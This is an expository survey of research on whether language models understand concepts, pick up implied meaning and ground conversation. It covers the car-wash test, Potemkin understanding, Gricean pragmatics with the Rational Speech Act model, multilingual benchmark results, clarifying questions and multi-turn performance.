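A similar problem spread across social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even the right answer proves little. A model might recommend driving because it has taken the car into account, or because driving is its usual answer to such questions. To tell these apart, one can ask about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card, when walking makes sense. They wrote 100 pairs of this type, with only tiny differences in wording, and scored each model by

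$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Here $p_A$ is how often the model chooses the more demanding action (such as driving) when an unstated requirement makes it necessary, and $p_R$ is how often it still does so after the requirement is removed. A perfect model scores 1, while a model that always chooses the more demanding action as a precaution scores 0.

| Model | Requirement applies ($p_A$) | Requirement removed ($p_R$) | Score ($S$) |
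|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The stronger models seldom missed a requirement but more often acted on one that wasn't there. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement but chose the more demanding action in 18% of the cases where it was unnecessary. The best model slightly outscored the human raters. The raters' score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed, so the other models may be closer to people than their scores in the table indicate.

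The original type of question, where an object has to be at the destination, was still the hardest. When the requirement applied, the ten models together answered 73% of these questions correctly, compared with at least 92% for the other types. GPT-5.4 answered only 47% correctly. In a separate experiment on seven smaller open-weight models, six recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving only once it was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. These models treated the need to bring the car as one factor to weigh against distance, when it should have determined the answer.

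### Potemkin understanding

People often judge understanding by asking for an explanation. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and write bad haikus, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to expose the mistake. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person would, the same questions may not expose the mistake.

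They express this formally. Let $X$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f: X \to \{0,1\}$ that labels each piece valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct one. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that, for every interpretation $f$ that a person might hold,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

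Any person who answers all the keystone questions about a concept correctly has understood it. A model has "Potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but gets other questions about the concept wrong. Exams designed for people are a valid test of a model only if it can misunderstand concepts in the same ways people can.

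GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when researchers asked it to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that did not rhyme. When they then asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it did not.

The main experiment covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether a model that had given a correct definition could recognise examples, produce its own and edit a text to fit or not fit the concept. The average "Potemkin rates" were 0.55 for recognising and 0.40 for both producing and editing.

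The 0.55 is a scaled figure, and the actual error rate was about 28%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50% errors, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. An online critique, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that this makes the results look worse than they are. The critique halves all three rates, but the note to the researchers' results mentions scaling only for recognition. If only the recognition rate was scaled, models failed about 40% of the time when producing or editing examples.

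The critique's other objections are stronger. The experiment did not give people the same tasks, and students who have memorised a definition often can't apply it, so it isn't clear that a correct definition is a keystone even for people. The researchers partly addressed this by also requiring several correct uses before crediting a model with understanding, but models that met this requirement did only modestly better afterwards. They also give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make. This claim is plausible for the rhyming poem, but less so for the bias questions, which used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

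*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects to treating understanding as all or nothing. Abilities vary in degree and are unevenly distributed among people too, so a striking failure doesn't prove that an ability is absent. This seems right, and it also means a correct definition doesn't prove full understanding.

### Tests on newer models

The models in the Potemkin experiment, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran related tests on ten models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model to produce something and later check it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 at producing a valid example of a concept and then recognising it. The models did much worse with exam questions. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 when it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the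 above" became correct, and then answer it.

These scores depend heavily on the details of the test. GPT-4o had the worst result in the 2025 experiment on whether models agree with themselves, but it came close to perfect agreement on several of the tasks involving examples in the 2026 tests, which used other concepts and questions. Agreement is also not a reliable sign of understanding, because a model can be consistently wrong or inclined to approve whatever it reads. In a comparison based on medical errors that doctors had confirmed, the models that agreed with themselves more also tended to repeat more of the errors, though the comparison included only ten models and this pattern could easily change.

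*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested whether models can list everything that satisfies a rule as well as they can judge individual items. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging in one set of tasks. When they had to write the list, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus 0.08 lower. Both had a large gap when the task involved code. People show a similar gap, since they find it easier to recognise things than to recall them.

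*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports the failure that most resembles the original Potemkin results. Three leading models had to work out and then use an invented law of nature, under which quantities in four very different areas all decay at the same rate. They identified the law in 7 of 15 trials but never passed the whole test. Typically, a model stated the new law correctly and then went back to ordinary physics when calculating an answer. The experiment is small, with five trials per model and a single law, but the test is harder to dismiss than most because a model can't have memorised the answers to an invented law.

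Training may narrow these gaps. UNED's *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, a summary of a 2026 study of multiple-choice tests, reports that models trained specifically to reason lost much less accuracy than others when researchers altered the answer options, and that model size made no reliable difference. All of these experiments predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so current models might do considerably better.

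*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the mixed results. In people, the abilities that make up understanding usually occur together, so someone who can explain how a refund affects the monthly figures can nearly always subtract it from them. A language model can have some of these abilities without the others. A company would therefore have to test a model on each part of an accountant's job separately, whereas it can trust a human accountant after a short interview.

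## Nuance: what speakers imply without saying

A manager asks whether the monthly sales report is ready, and an employee replies, "I've checked some of the branches." He hasn't said the report is unfinished, but she will conclude that it is. Pragmatics is the study of how context shapes what an utterance conveys, including inferences like hers. Complaints that AI misses nuance are largely about its pragmatics, which researchers can test more directly than whether a model really understands meaning.

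### Grice's maxims and implicature

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account in 1975. He thought that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that moment, an expectation he called the cooperative principle. He spelled it out in four maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for.
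- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without literally saying it. Some implicatures depend on the speaker obeying the maxims. If the employee had checked every branch, "all" would have been more informative than "some", so the manager infers that he hasn't. Others depend on the speaker openly breaking a maxim. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Jane's friend asks about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies, "The latte is unbelievable here." The reply is so obviously irrelevant that her friend concludes she doesn't want to discuss him. Long-winded wording can also imply something. *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* (Kang, 2026) gives the sentence "The intruders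 were the reason behind the passing of the victims", which hints that these were not straightforward killings.

A speaker can take back an implicature without contradicting himself, as in "I've checked some of the branches, in fact all of them." A presupposition, something the speaker takes for granted, is harder to remove and usually remains when the sentence is negated. "She forgot the refunds again" and "She didn't forget the refunds again" both presuppose that she has forgotten them before.

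Irony means saying roughly the opposite of what one thinks. In another of Hu and colleagues' examples, a father says "Oh, it is so pleasant here" while his children fight in the back of the car. A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another ("My new coworker is a block of ice"). On Grice's account, both produce implicatures, because the speaker says something plainly untrue and leaves the listener to work out why.

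### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice did not say how confident the manager should be in her conclusion. The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, puts numbers on it. The main idea is that a listener considers what the speaker would have said in each possible situation. The model has three formulas, in which $s$ is a situation, $u$ is an utterance, and ∝ means "in proportion to", with the results scaled so that they add up to 1:

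$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](s)\,P(s)$$

$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid s)\,P(s)$$

$P(s)$ is how likely the listener thought the situation was beforehand. $[\![u]\!](s)$ is 1 if the utterance is literally true in that situation and 0 if false. $C(u)$ is a penalty on the utterance, such as for the effort of saying it. The rationality parameter, $\alpha$, controls how strongly the speaker favours the most informative option.

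Suppose the employee has checked either all the branches or some but not all, and the manager considers these equally likely. The employee can say only "some" or "all". Both words take equal effort to say, and $\alpha$ is 1.

1. The literal listener, $L_0$, pays attention only to whether the words are true. "Some" is true in both situations, so this listener gives each a probability of 1/2. "All" is true in only one, which gets a probability of 1.
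2. The speaker, $S_1$, prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the truth. If he has checked every branch, "some" has a weight of 1/2 and "all" has a weight of 1, so he says "some" with probability (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. If he has checked only some of them, "all" would be false, so he always says "some".
3. The pragmatic listener, $L_1$, reasons about that speaker. On hearing "some", she compares 1 (for some but not all) with 1/3 (for all), and gives some-but-not-all a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

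The listener can be more confident when the speaker chooses his words more carefully. When $\alpha$ is 4, someone who had checked all the branches would say "some" only one time in 17, so the listener's probability that the speaker did not check them all rises from 3/4 to 17/18, or about 94%.

Context enters through $P(s)$. If the manager was 90% sure that he had checked every branch, because he always has by that time of the month, "some" raises the probability that he hasn't from 10% to only 19% (with $\alpha$ at 1 again). How strongly the same words hint at something depends on the setting, so a listener who misjudges the setting will also misjudge the hint.

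*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people reliably infer "not all" from "some" but are less inclined to infer "not hot" from "warm". The basic model's calculation above would treat both pairs alike. Researchers have also extended the model to irony, metaphor and polite requests, for example by giving the speaker social aims as well as informative ones.

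Nobody programs these steps into a language model, but Hu and colleagues suggest two ways it might still get the right answers. It might rely on surface cues, such as a cheerful remark in a gloomy story. Or it might have developed rough internal representations of what people believe and want, since these would help it predict what they write next. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

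### Tests from 2022 to 2024

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) used about the simplest test possible. For example, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he replies, "I have to work." The model must decide whether he means yes or no. For most models, the researchers checked which of the two endings the model gave a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2% on the 600 items.

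Base models, which have had only pretraining, mostly scored 60% or less. The largest version of GPT-3 got 57.7%. Fine-tuning on dialogue didn't seem to help, since BlenderBot, which was trained that way, got 53.4%. Fine-tuning on a wide variety of written instructions helped much more. One of OpenAI's models of this type scored 70.6%, or 79.6% when given five worked examples. A 2023 version of the paper added GPT-4, which scored about 82% and matched people when it reasoned step by step before answering.

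Hu and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities with PragMega, a set of multiple-choice questions that psychologists had written to study people. It covers white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, humour, broken conversational maxims and whether two sentences make a coherent story. There were 20 to 40 questions of each type, and 374 people had answered them. In one question, a man's wife points at a full bag of rubbish and asks, "Are you going out?" One wrong answer is the literal reading, that she wants to know his plans.

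The best models came close to human scores on some question types. They were weakest on humour, irony and broken conversational maxims, which all involve a speaker defying expectations. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 picked the right punchline only 55% of the time. When the larger models were wrong, they tended to choose the literal reading, as people did. But the models still did reasonably well on most tasks after the researchers shuffled the words of each story, so they may have got many answers from the vocabulary alone.

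*PUB* (2024) combined 14 tasks on implicature, presupposition and related topics. It concluded that models had not reached human level and that their scores varied a lot from task to task. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes scores as "well below human performance", citing only *PUB* as evidence.

Leading models have since caught up with people on the older tests. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) gave most of the PragMega questions to eight newer models in November 2026. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 97% in English and got every humour question right, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. It also scored 85.8% on the full collection of yes-or-no replies from which Ruis and colleagues drew their test, compared with the 86.2% that people had scored.

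A much smaller model can do nearly as well with the right training. *PragReST* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, with extra training in pragmatic reasoning. This version scored 85.8% on PragMega questions, compared with 86.4% for people. Some of this progress could be due to models having seen the PragMega questions in training, since they have been online for years. Tests with new material are therefore more informative.

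### Explaining a remark in free text

Multiple-choice questions include the right interpretation, so the model only has to recognise it. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked for written explanations instead. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The other might say, "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up", or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes, and the model has to explain what each conveys and why someone might prefer it to the other.

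The researchers tested 22 models or versions of models, many of them after pretraining, after fine-tuning, and again after further training on people's preferences. Another model, GPT-4.1, marked the explanations out of ten by comparing them with reference answers. Base models with 7 or 8 billion weights averaged about 6, and models that had completed all three stages of training generally got 8 or more. Larger models also did better. These results suggest that models learn more pragmatics from pretraining than Ruis and colleagues' near-chance scores implied, and that they learn more from the later training normally used to make chatbots.

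The score measures only how close a model's explanation was to a reference answer, so an 8 does not mean that the model explains remarks as well as people do. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, and three annotators approved about half of its attempts. The scoring might therefore favor models that write like a polished chatbot. Human raters mostly agreed with the scores GPT-4.1 gave, but the correlation fell from 0.85 for base models to 0.65 for the fully trained ones, which received the highest scores.

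### Slovene

*From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, October 2025) introduced two tests in Slovene, a language with far less text online than English. The larger one has 300 multiple-choice questions about remarks that either break one of Grice's maxims or are meant literally. Brglez and Vintar kept the answers to 240 of these private, and 57 volunteers provided the human scores. The table gives the results with instructions in Slovene.

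| Type of remark | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks Quality (such as irony) | 92% | 92% |
| Breaks Quantity | 81% | 66% |
| Breaks Relation | 89% | 85% |
| Breaks Manner | 67% | 67% |
| Literal | 95% | 97% |
| **Average** | **85%** | **81%** |

Most of GPT-5's deficit comes from the Quantity questions, in which the speaker says noticeably too little or too much. The version of GPT-5 used for chat did better on these questions, scoring 76%. At least some of their answers are debatable. In one question, a friend asks Ema how her holiday in a forest cabin was, and she says, "It was so green." The options include that the holiday did not impress her and "none of the above", and either is defensible.

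The smaller test adapts PragMega's irony, metaphor and humour questions. GPT-5 averaged 99%, although there were no human scores for comparison. The translators often had to invent new material because the jokes and images did not work in Slovene. In one English question, a mother calls her son's girlfriend "100% polyester", meaning that she seems fake. In the Slovene version, the girlfriend is playing blind mice, the Slovene name for blind man's buff. Brglez and Vintar warn that models may still have recognised the English questions behind the Slovene ones, or seen the original tests in training.

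### The same question in different situations

Keeping the words the same and changing the context can stop a model from relying on familiar phrases. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) does this with 300 everyday questions. When a stern father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is gaming, he means "stop playing and do it", but a panicked student who asks her classmates the same question means that she hasn't done hers. The model chooses from five interpretations, each of which would fit the question in some situation.

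On the 400 hardest items, people averaged 88%, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%. (The paper's introduction instead gives 76% for the best model and 89% for people.) This gap between models and people is one of the largest in any recent English test, but the researchers' choice of items exaggerates it. They selected these 400 partly because models and people disagreed about them. They also kept only items on which at least four out of five annotators agreed, so those annotators could not have averaged less than 80%. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%, though that may be too high because it wrote the scenarios.

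In most tests, models are too literal, but here they often read too much into a remark. In one scenario, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one who is struggling with the groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, while a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren think that models give too much weight to a single detail, especially a negative one. The stronger models in the car wash experiment made a similar mistake by acting on requirements that weren't there.

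Instructions can correct much of this in weaker models. When the researchers told GPT-5 Nano, a small version of GPT-5, to interpret people charitably, avoid strong conclusions and reason about the speaker's intentions, its score on the full set rose from 41% to as much as 73%, while the scores of larger models hardly changed.

Kang's July 2026 comparison found a smaller gap. Twenty native English speakers and two models answered the same 36 questions about sarcasm, numbers, "some" and "all", and roundabout wording. People averaged 92.1%, GPT-4o-mini 86.1% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 80.6%. Both models answered all the "some" and "all" questions correctly. They had more trouble with indirect phrasing, and Gemini got only two-thirds of the implied meanings right, compared with all of the literal ones.

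The differences in overall accuracy between people and these two models were not statistically significant, and one question was worth almost three percentage points. Kang also concedes that some questions had more than one plausible answer. "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board" was supposed to imply that she didn't paint it, but a reader could easily think it leaves the matter open. Both models were small, inexpensive systems from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to the best models of 2026.

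### Malay and the languages of India

Language models perform worse in languages with less training data. *Can Large Language Models Handle Discourse Particles?* (Yusoff, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies "kan" and "ke", two short words in colloquial Malay that add little to the literal content of a sentence but signal the speaker's attitude. "Dia dah makan, kan?" means "He already ate, right?", and "kan" suggests that the listener should agree. "Awak marah ke?" means "Are you mad?", and "ke" makes it a question. In other sentences, the same words can express sarcasm or annoyance.

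Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to sort 187 social media posts into seven functions, such as a real request for information or a rhetorical challenge. Their average accuracy was 28%, compared with 14% for guessing. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 35%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average only to 32%.

The test itself may partly explain these very low scores. The function of each post was labelled indirectly. Annotators recorded five features, such as how certain the speaker sounded, a computer program grouped posts with similar features, and linguists named the groups. A native speaker might well disagree with the resulting labels, and the study compares the models with chance, not with native speakers. When the models received the annotators' five features, their average rose to 52%. The researchers present this as evidence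 that the features help models reason about particles, but some improvement was inevitable because the labels were based on those features.

In a simpler task, the models had to decide whether "kan", "ke" or neither belonged in a gap. They averaged 43%, against 33% for guessing. This is weak evidence too, since more than one choice is often natural. Text also omits intonation, which carries much of the meaning of such words. Models also have trouble with English particles. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025) found that they could distinguish the basic senses of "just" but missed subtler differences.

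*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Native speakers wrote all 578 items from scratch, which avoids the problems of translation. In one item, someone arrives late and her aunt says in Punjabi, "The VIP has arrived, now we can start the program." All five models interpreted this as a sincere welcome. In another, a Hindi speaker answers an invitation with "Let's see, I'll try." Native speakers recognise this as a polite refusal, but the models predicted that she meant to come. A digital assistant that made this mistake would add the event to her calendar.

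In all four languages, every model did better on multiple-choice questions than at judging whether a statement followed from a remark, contradicted it or did neither. Google's Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model overall, got 86% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 43% of the judgments. When a remark was figurative and the statement contradicted its real meaning, the models usually took the remark literally. In the multiple-choice questions where one wrong option was clearly the literal reading, the models chose that option in 59% of their mistakes, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random.

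Spelling may account for a little of the difficulty. The researchers wrote the items in the Latin alphabet, as people often do online, and models did better on the multiple-choice questions when they were written in the languages' own scripts (76.5% compared with 70.6%). The study had no human score and did not include the leading commercial models. In the Slovene tests, GPT-5 did much better than most of the open models.

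Training data is the most likely reason for the differences between languages. Cao and colleagues compared English and Mandarin, which both have plenty of data. On average, the four models from Western companies scored about 10 points lower in Chinese than in English, while the four from Chinese companies scored about 3 points higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 93% in both. If lack of data is the problem, collecting more would help, but this could be slow for informal Malay or Punjabi, much of which people speak and never write down.

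### Humour and sarcasm in longer dialogue

Cao and colleagues also used scenes from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* for English and *My Own Swordsman* for Chinese. They shortened the background and changed the characters' names. Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions as the models.

| | English humour | English irony | English maxims | Chinese humour | Chinese irony | Chinese maxims |
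|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66% | 85% | 79% | 67% | 90% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 95% | 87% | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% | 85% | 65% | 78% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 50% | 52% | 42% | 85% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 48% | 47% | 10% | 35% | 23% |

Averaged over these three categories, every model did worse on the television scenes than on the short, purpose-written questions. Gemini still beat the native speakers in five of the six columns and was one point behind in the other. Models were doing badly on humour in 2022, but it is no longer a weakness of the best model in the test. The older or smaller open models are still far behind, which probably explains why researchers who test only such models keep reporting large gaps.

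Gemini's lead over people might be smaller than it looks. The correct answer to each humour question was the original punchline from *The Big Bang Theory*. Transcripts of the show are freely available online, and the researchers kept the dialogue's original wording, so a model could have memorised the punchlines. The human samples were small and came from one university. Memorisation can't explain all of Gemini's results, though, because the model did just as well on irony and maxims, for which the researchers wrote the answer options themselves.

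Choosing the funniest of five endings is also much easier than being funny, or than deciding whether a joke would be welcome.

### Disagreement among people

People don't agree perfectly about implied meaning, so a model shouldn't be expected to score 100%. In Ruis and colleagues' test, the best person got 92%, and some of the human errors were on questions with two reasonable readings. In about one in five of Arai and Ren's scenarios, fewer than four out of five people agreed. In Slovene, people got only two-thirds of the Manner questions right, the same as GPT-5. Where people disagree this much, a model's answer may be marked wrong only because it matches a minority interpretation.

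Models and people can score equally but make different mistakes. In the Chinese irony questions from television, 76% of the models' errors were literal readings, compared with 15% of the native speakers' errors. Someone who takes a joke literally can annoy a colleague more than someone who recognizes the joke but misjudges its point. However, the 76% figure combines all eight models, and the weaker ones made most of the errors, so it is weak evidence of how Gemini errs.

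The claim that AI can't pick up implied meaning is out of date for short English passages. It has more support in languages such as Malay and Punjabi, and in cases where a small change in the situation alters how much a remark implies. But the experiments tested models such as GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the gaps may already have narrowed. There is little sign that closing them requires a fundamentally new method, since larger models, more varied data and ordinary post-training have all raised scores.

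These tests make the task easier than it is at work, because they supply the relevant background and point to the remark that needs interpreting. A manager who says "These figures look high" might be hinting that somebody left out the refunds. An assistant has to notice the hint, perhaps in the middle of a long conversation about something else, and may need to know what happened last month. A model could get nearly full marks on multiple-choice questions about irony and still have the trouble Zvi Mowshowitz reported with GPT-6.2 Astra, which often failed to work out what he wanted.

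## Communication: shared context, clarification and other minds

A manager writes to an employee, "Can you send Priya the updated sales figures before the meeting?" Even this literal request leaves out most of what the employee needs to know. She can carry it out only because she already shares a lot of knowledge with the manager and can ask about the rest. People who complain that AI doesn't communicate as humans do often have this kind of cooperation in mind.

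### How people build common ground

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, compare a conversation to a piano duet, which two people can play only if they keep coordinating. The parties rely on their common ground, meaning what they both know, and know each other to know. Clark and Brennan call the process of adding to it grounding. (This is a different use of the word from Harnad's symbol grounding problem.)

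On their account, a speaker succeeds in asking a question only when the listener shows that she has understood it. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles over the last word. She says "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah".

People usually don't need to check like this. Listeners show that they understand by saying "uh huh", continuing to pay attention, or giving a reply that fits. How much evidence a speaker needs depends on the purpose of the conversation. Someone taking down a book's identification number will repeat it back, which would be odd in casual gossip.

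Clark and Brennan also think people try to minimise the total effort of both parties, not just their own. It is often less work to send a short, imperfect message and let the listener ask questions than to write one that covers everything. So the manager isn't being careless when she doesn't specify the meeting. But if the listener never asks, the speaker has to foresee every possible misunderstanding herself.

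### One request at work

An experienced colleague might deal with the gaps in the manager's message like this:

| What the message leaves open | What the colleague does |
|---|---|
| Who Priya is | Already knows: she runs finance and likes a one-page summary |
| Whether to subtract refunds | Already knows: the manager corrected this last month |
| Which meeting | Assumes Thursday's budget meeting, and says so in her reply |
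| Which file format | Assumes a spreadsheet, since she can easily send another version |
| What to do about the Leeds branch, which hasn't reported yet | Asks |

She might reply, "Will do, before Thursday's budget meeting. Leeds hasn't reported yet. Should I leave it out?" She asks only the question that matters, and by mentioning the meeting she gives the manager a chance to correct her guess about it.

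Roughly speaking, a question is worth asking when

$$p \times c > a$$

where $p$ is the chance that the best guess is wrong, $c$ is the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and $a$ is the cost of asking. Suppose that a question takes up one minute of the manager's time. If there is a 5% chance that she means another meeting, and the mistake would take ten minutes to fix, the expected cost of guessing is only half a minute, so the colleague should guess. If there is a 50% chance of handling Leeds wrongly, and redoing the figures would take an hour, the expected cost is 30 minutes and she should ask. An assistant that asked about every row of the table would be almost as annoying as one that never asked.

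A language model that receives only this message can't identify Priya or determine what the manager said about refunds last month, unless its harness supplies that information. Lacking it would be a failure of memory more than of communication, but the model could still identify what is missing and request it.

### Ambiguity and clarifying questions

A model must notice that a message has more than one reading before it can ask a useful question about it. For example, someone who says "I'm afraid the report is late" can be expressing a worry or politely giving bad news. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked models to write out the different readings of ambiguous sentences. Human raters accepted only 32% of GPT-4's attempts, compared with 90% of the readings in the researchers' dataset.

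That result is three years old, and newer models seem better at noticing missing information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) gave models problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge that lacked necessary information. The models usually detected this, but they underestimated how much was missing, asked for only some of it and stopped asking before they had enough to determine the answer. The experiment treated all questions as equally burdensome, so it didn't test whether models can tell when a question is worth the interruption.

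The earlier evidence is mostly about whether models ask questions at all. For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 human conversations in which one person was teaching, giving emotional support or persuading someone to donate to charity. At each of that person's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write its own version of the next message. In one English lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead congratulated her and told her it was a big responsibility.

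GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgment. In two of the three sets of conversations, it never asked a clarifying question. People asked clarifying questions in at most 4% of their turns, so most of the gap came from follow-up questions and acknowledgments.

Shaikh and colleagues partly blame post-training, concluding that training on people's preferences makes models less likely to do these things. This would make sense if raters prefer an answer that looks complete over a question. But their figures for one pair of open models are mixed. The version with preference training asked follow-up questions in 16% of its turns, compared with 20% for the version without it, but gave acknowledgments in 19%, compared with 12%. A simple instruction made GPT-3.5 ask follow-up questions in 42% of its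 turns, well above the human rate of 28%. Making a model ask more questions seems easier than making it ask them at the right time.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found that users in real chat logs asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, while the AI did so in 2%. In a set of conversations where a person played the assistant, that person also asked in only 2% of turns, so the gap doesn't show that a human assistant would have asked more often than the AI.

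Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with AI, but in only 3% with the human assistant. The AI gave much more than the user had asked for in 45% of its turns, compared with 5% for the human. These comparisons are rough because the human conversations covered somewhat different tasks. Misunderstandings also tended to cluster. In one set of logs, the chance that a user's message signalled a problem was 12% at the start and 30% straight after an earlier problem.

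The same researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 real opening messages, including "I need to remove a heart". For each message, the right response is to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or just answer. The models, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, while guessing would score 33%. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed, but asked the right type of question in only 2% of the other cases.

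The 23% probably makes the models look worse than they were. A small model, rather than a person, decided which messages needed a clarifying question. It predicted this from how users' conversations tended to continue, and its predictions were only moderately accurate. "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as needing clarification, so a good general answer would count as a failure. Still, the 2% figure is so low that models of 2024 and early 2025 must have asked too rarely. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% with a similar predictor indicating when to ask, although some improvement was inevitable because such predictors had also determined the correct answers.

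### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often add details over several messages without waiting to be asked. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well models cope with this. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, such as writing a short program, querying a database or solving a school mathematics problem, and split each into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages.

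A model that answers as soon as it has the rate of 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60 will give three hours. When it then reads that eight snowballs melt every hour, it has to discard this answer and divide 60 by the net rate of 12, which gives five hours.

On average, the 15 models scored 39% lower when an instruction came in pieces over several messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, fell from 97% to 44% on database queries. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original scores, so the change in wording explains little of the drop.

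The researchers ran each conversation ten times to find out whether the models had lost ability or reliability. If $S$ is the set of ten scores, each from 0 to 100, then

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude ($A$) is how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability ($U$) is the gap between its good and bad runs. Splitting the instructions reduced aptitude by 16% and increased unreliability by 112%, so Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly lose reliability.

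However, their definitions make this conclusion more likely. In four of the six types of task, an answer is either right or wrong. If a model went from solving such a task in all ten runs to solving it in only two, its aptitude would still be 100, and the whole decline would count as unreliability. Someone who has the conversation only once is worse off whether the decline is classed as lost aptitude or as unreliability.

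The models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own mistaken answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem. Restating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it received the full instruction at the start.

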